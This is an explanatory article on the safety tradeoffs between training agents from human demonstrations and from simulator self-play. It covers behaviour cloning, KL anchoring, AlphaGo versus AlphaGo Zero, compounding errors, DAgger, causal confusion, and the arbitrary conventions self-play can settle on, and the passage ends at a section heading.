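# Learning from human demonstrations versus pure simulator-based reinforcement learning: the safety tradeoffs

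## What are the two ways of training, and what would make one safer?

An artificial agent, a system that chooses actions to achieve a goal, can learn from human demonstrations or through reinforcement learning in a simulator. When learning from demonstrations, the agent copies recorded human behaviour and may later improve on it. In simulator-based reinforcement learning, it starts by acting at random in a computer model of the world and learns from a score. Researchers have used both methods to build agents that play board games, drive cars and control robots, and many working systems combine them.

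The choice matters for safety because each source of experience leaves something out. A score rarely captures the many small customs that help people get along. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, warn that driving agents trained without human data can settle on "effective but alien" conventions that are incompatible with people. Recordings of people include these customs, but they also include mistakes and lawbreaking, and they contain few of the rare moments when things go badly wrong.

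### A car at a junction

When a self-driving car waits to turn across oncoming traffic, its software might choose an action ten times a second, based on the current situation. The rule it uses to choose is called the *policy*. The policy is usually a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible action, such as 90% to waiting and 10% to going.

To train such a policy by trial and error, engineers need a *simulator* and a *reward*. Cornelisse and colleagues use a simulator of nine-second traffic scenes. Each simulated car observes its own state, up to 31 other road users within 50 metres, and the nearby road edges and lane lines. The sparse reward is +1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. *Reinforcement learning* then adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more probable. The reward doesn't depend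 on lanes, following distances or whose turn it is, so, as Cornelisse and colleagues point out, a car could earn the full reward while driving in reverse or on the wrong side of the road.

In *self-play*, copies of the agent's policy drive the other cars. They drive badly at first and improve as the agent does, so training gets harder at about the right pace without anyone designing a curriculum.

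*Demonstrations* are recordings of the situations people faced and the action they took in each. Traffic recordings usually contain positions but not pedal or wheel movements, so Cornelisse and colleagues compute the action that would have carried the car from each recorded position to the next. *Behaviour cloning* trains a policy, here a neural network, to predict those actions. For every recorded moment, the loss that training minimizes is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the action the driver took. If the driver waited, the loss is about 0.1 if the network had given waiting a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if it had given it 0.1. Training uses no reward, not even for reaching the destination.

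### What the human data does

Between pure copying and pure trial and error lie several recipes, which differ in how much hold the recordings keep over the finished agent.

Cloning alone trains only on the recordings. *Offline reinforcement learning* also uses a fixed dataset, but each recording carries a reward, and training favours the actions that led to better outcomes. Suppose the dataset holds recordings of a hundred drivers at the junction, three of whom turned too early and hit something. A clone learns to turn too early about 3% of the time. An offline learner has the information to avoid this mistake, though it can never try an alternative and see what happens.

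In a *warm start*, reinforcement learning begins from the cloned policy and then optimizes only the reward, so human habits survive only if the reward does not train them away. With an *anchor*, the human influence lasts longer, because engineers freeze the cloned policy and penalize the agent throughout reinforcement learning for differing from it. An anchored agent need not start from the cloned policy. The driving policies of Cornelisse and colleagues start from random behaviour, with the penalty applied from the outset. *Self-play from scratch* also starts from random behaviour but uses no demonstrations at any point.

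The common shorthand "demonstrations versus simulation" is therefore misleading. A purely cloned agent learns only from recordings, but an agent with a warm start or an anchor also goes through reinforcement learning, and it can do most of its learning in a simulator. Cornelisse and colleagues trained their anchored and unanchored cars for the same 20 billion simulated steps, about 63 years of driving, and the anchor in their headline result came from 30 minutes of human driving. Even the unanchored car used some human data, since recorded traffic supplied its road layouts, starting positions and destinations, but it had no record of how people drove from start to destination.

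### Measuring the distance between two policies

An anchor needs a number for "how different", and the usual choice is the *KL divergence*, short for Kullback–Leibler. For one situation, take each action's probability under the anchor, multiply it by the natural logarithm of the ratio between the anchor's probability and the policy's, and add up the results:

D(anchor ‖ policy) = Σ anchor(a) × ln[ anchor(a) / policy(a) ]

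Suppose the anchor policy waits at the junction with probability 0.9 and goes with probability 0.1, while a second policy does each half the time. The KL divergence is then 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37. KL divergence is not symmetric, so swapping the two policies gives a different answer.

| Policy at the junction | Anchor first | Policy first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| wait 0.9, go 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
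| wait 0.5, go 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| wait 0.1, go 0.9 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| never wait, always go | infinite | 2.30 |
| always wait, never go | infinite | 0.11 |

Cornelisse and colleagues put the anchor first in the formula. The penalty is then infinite if the policy rules out anything people do, even occasionally. A car that never waits and a car that never goes therefore both get an infinite penalty, although only the one that never waits is likely to hit someone. With the policy first, the car that never goes scores almost the same as a human driver, and the car that never waits gets a much larger penalty. That difference arises only because people in this example mostly wait, since the formula doesn't measure harm in either order.

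A *KL penalty* is this quantity multiplied by a weight and added to the training loss. Cornelisse and colleagues average the quantity over the situations that the learning policy reaches, which can include situations no recorded driver was ever in, where the anchor's probabilities are extrapolated.

### Drift, exploitability and predictability

"Safer" is too vague to test, so it helps to break off three properties that researchers can measure.

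*Drift* is the growing difference between an agent's behaviour and that of people in the same situations. One common measure is the KL divergence from a cloned policy, which is only as good as the clone. In new scenes, a clone trained by Cornelisse and colleagues on about 10 minutes of driving data picked the exact recorded action 23.4% of the time, compared with 52.8% when trained on 30 hours. The other common measure, which needs no clone, is how often the agent's preferred action matches the one a person took. A perfect score on this measure is unattainable because two good drivers facing the same gap may do different things.

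*Exploitability* is how much an opponent trained against a fixed policy can gain from it. For a self-driving car, it can be measured by freezing the car's policy and training a second driver that is rewarded for getting through the junction first. If that driver discovers that the car brakes whenever another vehicle edges out, it will take the right of way every time. The measured gain is a lower bound, because a better-trained opponent might gain more. Exploitability also has no fixed relation to drift, since an agent can behave exactly as people do and be easy to bully for the same reasons they are.

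*Predictability* is how well people, or a model of people, can forecast what an agent will do and how it will fail. To measure it, researchers can ask observers to watch the car approach a junction and write down the probability that it will go, then score those forecasts against what it does. Observers should also predict which junctions it will get wrong, since an agent that is easy to forecast in ordinary conditions may still fail in a way nobody expected.

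A car can drift far from human driving and still be predictable. If it stops for ten seconds at every junction, it drives like no human, but its behaviour is easy to predict. Even a faithful copy of a human driver can be unpredictable, because if the driver goes only one time in ten, it is uncertain whether the copy will go on any particular occasion. Tesla's *Article 39*, the carmaker's safety case to European regulators for its driver-assistance system, comes close to treating predictability as the opposite of drift when it lists predictability among the properties that emerge from imitating good human drivers. That may well be true, but it needs forecasts of the car's behaviour to back it up.

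### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

The best-known pair of examples comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, built at the AI company DeepMind. The researchers first cloned human players from 30 million positions recorded on an online Go server. The clone predicted the human move in 57.0% of new positions. They then copied its weights into a second network as a warm start and improved that network by reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, in games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. After this training, the second network won more than 80% of its games against the clone.

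AlphaGo used tree search, playing out possible continuations before choosing a move, and it needed a policy to propose moves worth examining. Silver and colleagues found that the clone, though the weaker player, did this better than the improved network, presumably because people consider a range of promising moves while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. So a network trained on human moves still guided the search in every match AlphaGo played. The improved network contributed indirectly, through self-play games used to train another network to judge who was winning.

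AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and a later version, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. DeepMind then removed human games from the training altogether. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started from random weights and was given only the rules. For each move of a self-play game, it ran a search of 1,600 simulated continuations, which usually produced better move probabilities than the network did alone. Training adjusted the network to match those probabilities more closely and to predict the winner of the game, and the improved network made the next round of search stronger. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0.

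In the same paper, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of identical design to predict human moves from recorded games, and used it with search as a rival player. The self-taught AlphaGo Zero overtook this player within 24 hours of training, but it was worse at predicting human moves. On a separate set of professional games, its network picked the professional's move 49.0% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the human-trained network.

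Five percentage points is a small gap for a system that had never seen a human game. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, reached 51.3%, so greater strength did not take it further from the professionals on this measure, though its network was also twice as deep, which makes the comparison less clear. The self-taught network also had the smaller error in predicting who would win those professional games, 0.177 against 0.207, according to the paper's table of results, although its running text gives the opposite result. However, move-matching counts every move equally, so two players can agree on all the routine replies and differ on the few moves that decide the game with little effect on the percentage.

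What AlphaGo Zero learned suggests some differences of that sort. It rediscovered standard corner sequences from professional play, then came to prefer variations that nobody had known. It learned ladders, a capturing pattern that human beginners are taught in their first lessons, only late in training. An observer who saw it play a sophisticated opening halfway through training might have wrongly predicted that it understood ladders, and could not have found the mistake from the move-matching score.

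### Why most comparisons mislead

AlphaGo Zero also had a different network, different inputs and a simpler search, so the 100–0 result can't be attributed to the absence of human data alone. Silver and colleagues held the training data fixed to measure the effect of the network design, and found that one change added over 600 Elo points and a second added around another 600. A 200-point Elo lead means winning about 75% of the time. In DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) acknowledge the other differences but give the main credit to the change of algorithm, which is hard to reconcile with gains of that size from the network alone.

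A third program, AlphaGo Master, shows this more directly. It had the same network design, learning algorithm and search algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it began from human games. In the group's tournament, AlphaGo Lee rated 3,739, Master 4,858 and the larger AlphaGo Zero 5,185. Lee and Master both started from human data, yet the gap between them is more than three quarters of the gap between Lee and Zero. Master against Zero is the closer test, and Zero won that match 89–11. But Master also kept hand-built input features and an older method of evaluating positions by fast playouts, so the 327-point gap between them does not isolate the effect of starting from human games, and may not isolate the effect of any single difference.

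The comparison with the human-trained network of identical design is also limited, because that network never went through reinforcement learning. The result compares copying with self-play but doesn't show what a warm start or an anchor would have done. Both networks trained for three days, but self-play used more compute because it also had to generate millions of games.

Rewards cause a similar problem. Cornelisse and colleagues count nine individually tuned reward terms in GIGAFLOW, a driving system trained by self-play without demonstrations. A good deal of human judgement about driving went into those terms. If such a system drives courteously, we learn little about self-play itself, because its designers put the courtesy in through the rewards.

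A clean test changes only one thing. Cornelisse and colleagues come close to this. They use a KL penalty to pull one car towards human driving and set the penalty's weight to zero for the other, keeping the network, reward, training settings and amount of simulated experience the same. Any difference between the two cars then comes from the penalty. Few studies are built this way. The others can still be useful, but they compare whole training setups, which may differ in several ways.

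### Human-like and safe

A clean test might show that human data keeps an agent from drifting away from human behavior, but it would take a further argument to show that this makes the agent safer.

Driving as humans do can make a car safer. At a junction, other drivers act on expectations about what a car will do, and a car that defies them is dangerous however skilful it is. Tesla uses similar reasoning when it asks European regulators to let its system exceed the detected speed limit in some cases to match the surrounding traffic. The company reports that, in 708 sampled stretches where the system went over the limit, it stayed at or below the median speed of nearby vehicles in 98% of the high-speed cases. Tesla has an interest in the outcome, and its figures show that the car sped no more than most nearby traffic, not that its speed was safe.

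Where researchers have measured likeness and safety separately, the policy that drove most like humans was not the safest. Cornelisse and colleagues scored several driving policies for realism, meaning how closely the simulated motion resembled recorded traffic. An imitation-based model called SMART scored 0.755, and their own anchored policy scored 0.725. Yet SMART caused collisions in 1.6% of test scenes, compared with about 0.7% for the anchored policy. The two policies also differed in network and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of imitation, but the more realistic policy still crashed more often. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes one case in which a cloned policy followed a slowing car with a well-centred, straight-ahead plan and hit it from behind, while a version trained through self-play braked and then steered around it.

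Human drivers also habitually break rules. In January 2022 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, acknowledged a recall of 53,822 Teslas whose software could roll through all-way stop junctions. NHTSA's *Vehicle May Fail to Stop at Stop Sign* (2022) notes that failing to stop can increase the risk of a crash. Tesla had built in that behaviour deliberately and could switch it off with an update. Its later system learned the same habit from videos of human driving. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reports Tesla's estimate that only 0.5% of drivers come to a full stop at stop signs, and Musk's remark that Tesla specially trained the system to obey them because regulators insisted. The system still rolled over the line at one stop sign during the demonstration.

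If we take that 0.5% at face value, a car that always stops completely, as the law requires, has a divergence from human habit of ln(1/0.005), or about 5.3, with the policy as the first argument. That is higher than the 2.3 for the reckless car at the junction, which never waits for a gap.

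## Is copying people safe on its own?

A cloned policy can predict human actions very well and still drive off the road. In *An Invitation to Imitation*, Bagnell (2015) describes a simple program trained on recordings of a person steering a kart around a track in a video game. The program learned to predict the steering from the picture on the screen, and it predicted new recordings about as well as the ones it had trained on, so it had not just memorized them. But when it steered the kart itself, it failed three or four times a lap, and training on more recordings did not fix this.

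The clone's actions determine which pictures it gets next. The recordings come from someone who mostly kept to the middle of the track. If the clone steers slightly wrong, the kart moves towards the edge, where the picture looks unlike most of the training data, so the next prediction is likely to be worse. Researchers call this mismatch between the situations in training and in use *distribution shift*. A program that labels photographs doesn't cause this problem for itself, because mislabelling one photograph doesn't change the next.

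### How errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose a task lasts T steps (its *horizon*), and each step has a penalty between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). In the situations the human gets into, the clone picks a different action from the human with average probability ε. For simplicity, suppose the human always does the same thing in the same situation.

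1. Until its first mistake, the clone has done exactly what the human would have done, so it is still in a situation the human could have been in.
2. The chance that the first mistake comes at a given step is therefore no more than the clone's error rate at that step. Added up over all the steps, these rates come to Tε.
3. After the first mistake the recordings guarantee nothing. In the worst case every remaining step costs 1, and there are at most T of them.
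4. The expected extra cost is therefore at most Tε × T = T²ε.

A car that chooses an action ten times a second takes 100 steps in ten seconds. If the clone has a 1% error rate at every step, the probability that it makes no mistakes is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one mistake is 63%. The bound is 100² × 0.01 = 100, the same total as failing at every step, so it guarantees nothing. The bound is loose because it counts all T steps as failures wherever the first mistake falls. The fourth column below counts only the steps from the first mistake onwards.

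| Steps | Chance of a mistake | Expected cost if each mistake spoils one step | Expected cost if the clone never recovers | Bound T²ε |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 50 | 39% | 0.5 | 11 | 25 |
| 100 | 63% | 1 | 37 | 100 |

Going from 10 steps to 50 makes the task five times as long and the total error without recovery about twenty times as large. This growth is not just an artefact of the proof. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example in which a program predicts a sequence and each answer depends on the one before. By its formula, a program that errs 1% of the time when given the correct previous answer will get about 29 answers in 100 wrong when it has to rely on its own.

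Still, most disagreements with the human are harmless, but the bound treats every one as a potential disaster. The danger depends on whether the clone can recover. The clone that Cornelisse and colleagues trained on 30 hours of driving missed the exact recorded action almost half the time, but in many of those cases it presumably just braked or turned a little more or less than the driver did.

### Asking the human again

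Ross and colleagues' method, *DAgger* (short for dataset aggregation), teaches recovery by collecting data in the situations the clone gets itself into. An ordinary clone drives first, and for each situation it reaches, the human gives the action they would have taken. In the simplest version, the clone stays in control and the human's answers only go into the dataset. A new clone then trains on all the data so far, and the cycle repeats.

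In the kart game, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. After 5 rounds the kart almost never fell off the track, and after 15 it never did. Adding the same amount of ordinary human driving brought no improvement, because the laps were much alike and didn't show how to recover. Ross and colleagues also tried Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the demonstrator. The planner always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so a clone that ended up pressed against one had no example of how to get out and often stayed there. With DAgger, when the clone got stuck in the early rounds, the planner supplied the right buttons for that position, and later clones got free.

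The improved guarantee depends on u, the most harm one wrong action can cause if the human takes over straight afterwards. If the human starts in control of all T steps and hands them to the clone one at a time, each handover adds at most u, and only when the clone disagrees with the human. The total extra harm is therefore at most uTε, where ε is the clone's error rate in the situations it reaches, which are the ones DAgger trains on. If the human can correct any mistake with at most three bad steps, a 1% error rate over 100 steps adds at most three bad steps.

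But u can be as large as T. If one wrong action sends a real car over a cliff, the human can't correct it afterward, and the guarantee is no better than before. These are also the mistakes people care most about. DAgger also needs a half-trained policy to drive while a person labels the situations it reaches, which is awkward in traffic. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) points out that the labelling is hard too, because the person has to give quick control commands without feeling their effect.

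### When the quadratic growth disappears

For years the T² bound was a standard argument against pure cloning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that part of the problem lay in the choice of loss and how researchers had analysed it. The older analysis estimates the average error per step, then multiplies it by the number of steps to cover the chance of a mistake anywhere. The newer analysis bounds the error over the whole recording directly.

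They use the loss from the junction example, known as the logarithmic loss. Added up over a recording, it measures how probable the policy makes the human's entire sequence of actions, so minimizing it fits whole sequences. Suppose training picks from N candidate policies using n recordings, and R is the largest total reward the task can give. Combining two of their results, with probability at least 1 − δ the clone falls short of the demonstrator by no more than

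8R × ln(N/δ) / n

The bound on the shortfall doesn't depend on the horizon. With a million candidates, 10,000 recordings and δ = 0.05, the shortfall is at most 1.3% of R, whether the task takes 100 steps or 100,000.

This result holds only if the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, the demonstrator's exact policy is among the candidates, and R stays fixed as the task gets longer. If every step can earn a reward, R grows with T, and the shortfall grows linearly with T. Keeping the growth linear also requires the policy to use the same parameters at every step. If a separate rule is learned for each step, the growth is quadratic again, in line with the T² bound that *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives for small problems.

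People break at least two of these conditions. First, they don't always act the same way in the same situation. Foster and colleagues prove that quadratic growth is unavoidable for such demonstrators when rewards add up over the task, unless mistakes are easy to recover from. According to the summary in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026), the shortfall also shrinks more slowly for them, with the square root of the number of recordings, so halving it takes four times as many. Second, people act on information the clone doesn't receive. For example, a camera-only network can't represent the policy of a driver who responds to the sound of a siren, because it has no audio input.

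In a simulated walking task of up to 500 steps and an Atari game of up to 300, Foster and colleagues found that the shortfall stayed flat or fell slightly as tasks got longer. But the demonstrators were agents trained by reinforcement learning, so the experiments don't test imitation of people. Spencer and colleagues had already criticized popular imitation benchmarks as too easy for this purpose, because the network could represent the demonstrator exactly and plain cloning solved them.

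### Steering angles

Counting exact matches also works poorly for continuous actions, such as steering angles and joint movements. If the human turns the wheel 12.00 degrees and the clone turns it 12.01, that counts as a mistake. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) show in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a clone can come ever closer to the demonstrator's actions while its error rate, counted this way, stays at 100%. The guarantees of Ross and Bagnell and of Foster and colleagues both rely on exact matches or something close to them.

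Simchowitz and colleagues construct tasks in which disturbances die away on their own and the demonstrator behaves smoothly and consistently, yet the clone's error over T steps grows at least as fast as 1.05 to the power T, until it reaches a ceiling. At that rate, a small error is multiplied by about 130 over 100 steps and by about 17,000 over 200. The error grows because the recordings fit two machines that respond slightly differently to commands, and corrections that steady one destabilize the other. The result applies to any method that learns from recordings alone, including offline reinforcement learning, if the resulting policy is a smooth function of the current state with at most a fixed amount of added noise.

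These are worst cases, and robotics engineers already use techniques that avoid them. One is *action chunking*, where the policy commits to a short sequence of actions before it looks at the state again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that chunking prevents the exponential growth when the machine settles down by itself. When it doesn't, the paper recommends adding small random disturbances while the demonstrator acts, so that the recordings include recoveries. This avoids DAgger's repeated questions, provided that the demonstrator can recover from the disturbances. This method is much easier to use with a robot arm in a laboratory than with a car on a public road.

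### The brake light

A network trained to copy human drivers can drive worse when it is given more information. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two such networks with identical designs. One sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the car brakes. The other sees the same picture with the dashboard masked. If the human driver brakes for three seconds, making ten decisions a second, the light is already on for 29 of the 30 braking decisions. The network that sees the dashboard can therefore score very well in training by braking whenever the light is on, while the other has to learn to look for pedestrians. On the road, the first network never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after the car brakes.

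This is *causal confusion*, in which the clone treats an effect of the human's action as its cause. De Haan and colleagues added the demonstrator's previous action to the clones' inputs in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. In the Atari games, it appeared as a symbol on the screen. All the clones predicted new demonstrations with almost no error, but those with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, or never did. In Pong, the clone with the symbol scored worse than the clone without it, even though it predicted the demonstrator's actions better.

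They also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, in which the clone with the lower prediction error drove worse. The clone given the car's recent path had a perplexity of 0.83, against 0.99 for the clone without it, but it covered about half the distance and needed 2.9 interventions on average, against 1.3.

To fix the problem, de Haan and colleagues train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then try different subsets and keep the one that earns the most reward. In the two control tasks, this method found the right inputs within tens of trial runs. Asking the demonstrator also worked in those tasks, with far fewer questions than DAgger needed, but it failed in the Atari games. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes a fix that needs no trial runs for the common case where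 the clone copies its own previous action.

Spencer and colleagues dispute the diagnosis. They argue that the clone in de Haan's experiments can observe everything that matters, so it would learn the right rule from unlimited data covering every situation. They attribute the failure to distribution shift made worse by feedback, where a car that brakes by mistake keeps braking in response to its own braking. They accept that things would be different if the true cause were hidden, which is how *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) models the example, with the road hazard as an unobserved cause of both the braking and the light. The disagreement matters in practice because broader recordings should help if the camera can pick up the pedestrian, but more recordings of the same kind won't help if only the human driver could see him.

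### Copying people's flaws

A clone that had none of these problems and reproduced its demonstrators exactly would still make their mistakes as often as they do. Scattered mistakes are the easiest to remove. For example, if three drivers in a hundred turn too early, a clone that always takes its most probable action will wait like the other 97.

Even occasional mistakes by the demonstrator make copying much harder over long tasks. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies how many recordings a learner needs to match a good policy when the demonstrator follows that policy but sometimes slips at random. The number grows exponentially with the length of the task. Roughly speaking, to learn what the good policy does at step 100, the learner needs recordings that reach step 100 without a slip. If the chance of a slip at each step is 1%, 37% of recordings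 reach step 100 without one. If the chance is 5%, only 0.6% do. If the learner can act for itself and ask the same fallible demonstrator about each situation it reaches, the number of rounds needed grows only polynomially. Most of these proofs assume that the learner knows how often and in what way the demonstrator slips, and the experiments use arithmetic problems with artificial demonstrators.

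Shared habits are harder to remove than random slips. If nearly all drivers roll through stop signs, as Tesla estimates, a clone that always picks the most probable action will break the law at every stop sign. DAgger won't help if the person correcting the clone rolls through them too. The choice of which drivers to record also matters, because the clone copies their habits.

Demonstrators also differ. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, lists varying operator styles among the problems with demonstration data. Suppose one driver passes an obstacle by steering 10 degrees left and another by steering 10 degrees right. A network trained to minimize the squared error will predict the average, straight ahead, and hit the obstacle. A network that assigns probabilities to several actions can avoid this, but it still mixes the drivers' styles. It may drive cautiously at one junction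 and aggressively at the next, even if every driver in the data was consistently one or the other. It also copies novices as faithfully as experts, because the training includes no reward to distinguish them.

### Where the recordings run out

Cloning therefore limits drift only in situations the recordings cover. Researchers usually test a clone on held-out recordings, which also show only situations that people got into, so the test misses the situations where the clone acts least like a person. To measure drift there, they have to put the clone in control. An opponent who can push the clone into unfamiliar situations may find it easy to exploit. The clone is also hard to predict, because its failures may not look like human ones. Someone who had watched the kart take ten corners cleanly might expect it to run a little wide on the eleventh, but would hardly expect it to drive off the edge.

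A simulator lets the clone reach these situations without putting anyone in danger. Spencer and colleagues show that a simulator and the original recordings can be enough, with no further questions to the human, if the demonstrators at least occasionally visited every situation the clone will reach. Where they never did, the clone needs another source of feedback on what to do. DAgger asks a person for the right action, while reinforcement learning uses a reward, so a simulated car can leave its lane repeatedly and learn which actions help it recover.

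The recordings are still useful. *Physical AI* also reports that human demonstrations have solved tasks that the reinforcement-learning methods in the same comparison could not. But once a reward replaces the human, the reward determines what counts as a recovery, and that could include one that leaves the car on the wrong side of the road.

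## Why does self-play settle on habits that people do not share?

A reward for arriving without a crash doesn't depend on which side of the road cars use, so self-play can settle on either left or right. Game theorists call this a *coordination game*, in which the players want the same outcome and have several good ways to reach it, but only if everyone picks the same one.

### Choosing a side of the road

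Suppose two cars drive toward each other on an unmarked road, and each keeps to its own left or right. Both cars get the reward in the table.

| | Other car keeps left | Other car keeps right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This car keeps left | +1 | −1 |
| This car keeps right | −1 | +1 |

If both cars keep left, neither gains by switching sides on its own, and the same is true if both keep right. A combination of choices with this property is a *Nash equilibrium*, and a *convention* is one of several equilibria in a coordination game.

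In self-play, whether the copies settle on keeping right or left depends on chance. If the copies keep right with probability p, keeping right earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, and keeping left earns 1 − 2p. At p = 0.51, right earns 0.02 and left earns −0.02, so training makes keeping right a little more probable. This increases the advantage of keeping right, and eventually every copy does it. If the random starting weights had given p = 0.49, every copy would have ended up keeping left.

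Driving involves many such choices, including who goes first at a narrow bridge and what a flash of the headlights means. Ten independent two-way conventions can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. If self-play is equally likely to settle on any of these combinations, it matches the human one in 1 of every 1,024 runs on average. An average run gets five of the ten conventions right, but it is still unsafe if the side of the road is among the five it gets wrong. Identifying the human combination takes only ten either-or facts, so a small amount of human data could help a lot.

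### Why Go is different

Go is a two-player zero-sum game, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose two separate runs of self-play each reach an equilibrium, the first with strategy A for Black and B for White, and the second with A′ and B′. V(A, B) is Black's average result when A plays B.

1. B is White's best reply to A, so swapping in B′ cannot make things worse for Black: V(A, B′) ≥ V(A, B).
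2. A′ is Black's best reply to B′, so A cannot do better against B′ than A′ does: V(A, B′) ≤ V(A′, B′).
3. Therefore V(A, B) ≤ V(A′, B′). The same argument with the runs exchanged gives the opposite inequality, so all these values are equal.

Strategies from different runs therefore work equally well against each other's opponents. By step 1, a human opponent who plays differently cannot lower Black's average result. This guarantee holds only if training has fully converged, which is hard to establish in a game as large as Go, and it doesn't extend to games with more than two sides, such as Diplomacy.

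On the road, step 1 is reversed. Both cars share the same reward, so the best reply to A is also the best partner A could have, and replacing that partner can't improve the result. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with two small games. When the human makes a mistake, the agent gets 7 points instead of the expected 3 in the competitive game, but 1 instead of the expected 8 in the cooperative game.

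### Adding a few observations

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, tested whether a few observations could steer self-play to the convention of the group an agent would later join. They added behaviour cloning to self-play, so that each simulated agent learned both from its reward and from the group's observed actions. This is much like anchoring self-play to a cloned policy, except that the agent learns directly from the recorded actions instead. It has to learn whatever the recordings don't cover through self-play.

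In a traffic game, ten agents moved on a grid, each seeing only its immediate surroundings. An agent gained 1 point for reaching a goal and lost 5 for hitting another agent. In 20 runs of ordinary self-play, some groups learned to keep left and others to keep right, and an agent moved into a group with the other convention scored poorly. Agents whose self-play was augmented with just 20 observed actions, two from each driver, learned which side the group used and scored almost as well as agents that had trained with it. An agent trained only to imitate the same 20 actions could not drive well.

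In a second game, a speaker told a listener which of three landmarks to approach by sending one of 20 symbols. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to give each landmark its own symbol, and a speaker and a listener from separate runs could not understand each other. Cloning was enough to train the speaker, which only has to learn three symbols, but it failed badly for the listener, which also has to learn to move. Augmented self-play succeeded for the listener with relatively few observations.

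The third game was a *stag hunt*. An agent earned 1 point for stepping on a plant, and both agents earned 5 if they stepped on the stag together. If a trip to the stag takes as long as a trip to a plant, hunting earns more on average than gathering only when the partner comes more than one time in five. Untrained partners hardly ever do, so agents in ordinary self-play learned to gather plants and never learned to hunt together in any run. Lerer and Peysakhovich had to change the rewards to create agents that hunted. After observing these hunters, agents trained with the original rewards often learned to join them, and scored higher than two ordinary agents that had trained together.

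The stag hunt also exposes a weakness in the *cross-play test*, a common check for arbitrary conventions. Researchers train several agents by the same method from different random starting weights, then pair them with each other. This reveals the problem in the traffic game, where some agents learn to drive on the left and others on the right. But in the stag hunt, every run settles on plants, so the agents would pass the test and still abandon any partner who hunts.

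Lerer and Peysakhovich also prove, for a simple learning rule, that observations can only widen the range of starting points that lead to the group's convention. The proof covers games where an agent gains more from following a convention the more closely its partner follows it. A permanent pull towards the data carries some risk, though. Suppose five agents choose A or B and each earns a point for every other agent that made the same choice. If one agent is forced to choose A to match the data, the other four can settle on B, and the group is stuck with a split that would not otherwise be stable. The experiments used a permanent pull and showed no sign of this problem, but the group in each experiment consisted of trained agents with one settled convention, and people may have several.

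### Cooking with people

Carroll and colleagues tested self-play agents with people in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a dish and deliver it. Both get 20 points for each soup delivered.

They recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens and trained a clone on half of the recordings. The agent then learned by reinforcement learning with this clone as its partner, which behaved roughly like a person. A second clone, trained on the other half, took the place of people in the first round of tests.

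Self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves but much worse with this stand-in, where they struggled to match even a plain clone. Agents trained with the cloned partner did better with the stand-in than either the self-play agents or the plain clone. The pattern was weaker with 60 people recruited online. The agent trained with a cloned partner scored higher than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about the same as the best of them in the other two. Its overall lead over ordinary self-play narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06) when all games were included. The lead was significant (p = 0.01) after Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games in which people seemed to be watching or obstructing the agent instead of cooking.

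The failures looked like clashes of convention. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents usually acted as if everyone would move clockwise, or everyone anticlockwise, and kept bumping into people until the person gave way. In another kitchen, they used only one of two pots and waited beside it for a soup while their human partner filled the other. People learned to work around these habits, which probably helps explain why the gap was smaller with people than with the clone. The score doesn't record who had to adapt, so it misses some of the extra effort these habits required of people.

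Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation. A clone acts more randomly than a trained self-play agent, so the agent trained with it may have benefited from seeing more varied situations, whether or not the variety came from humans. They thought this unlikely, but suggested testing it by training one agent across many kitchens.

### Variety without demonstrations

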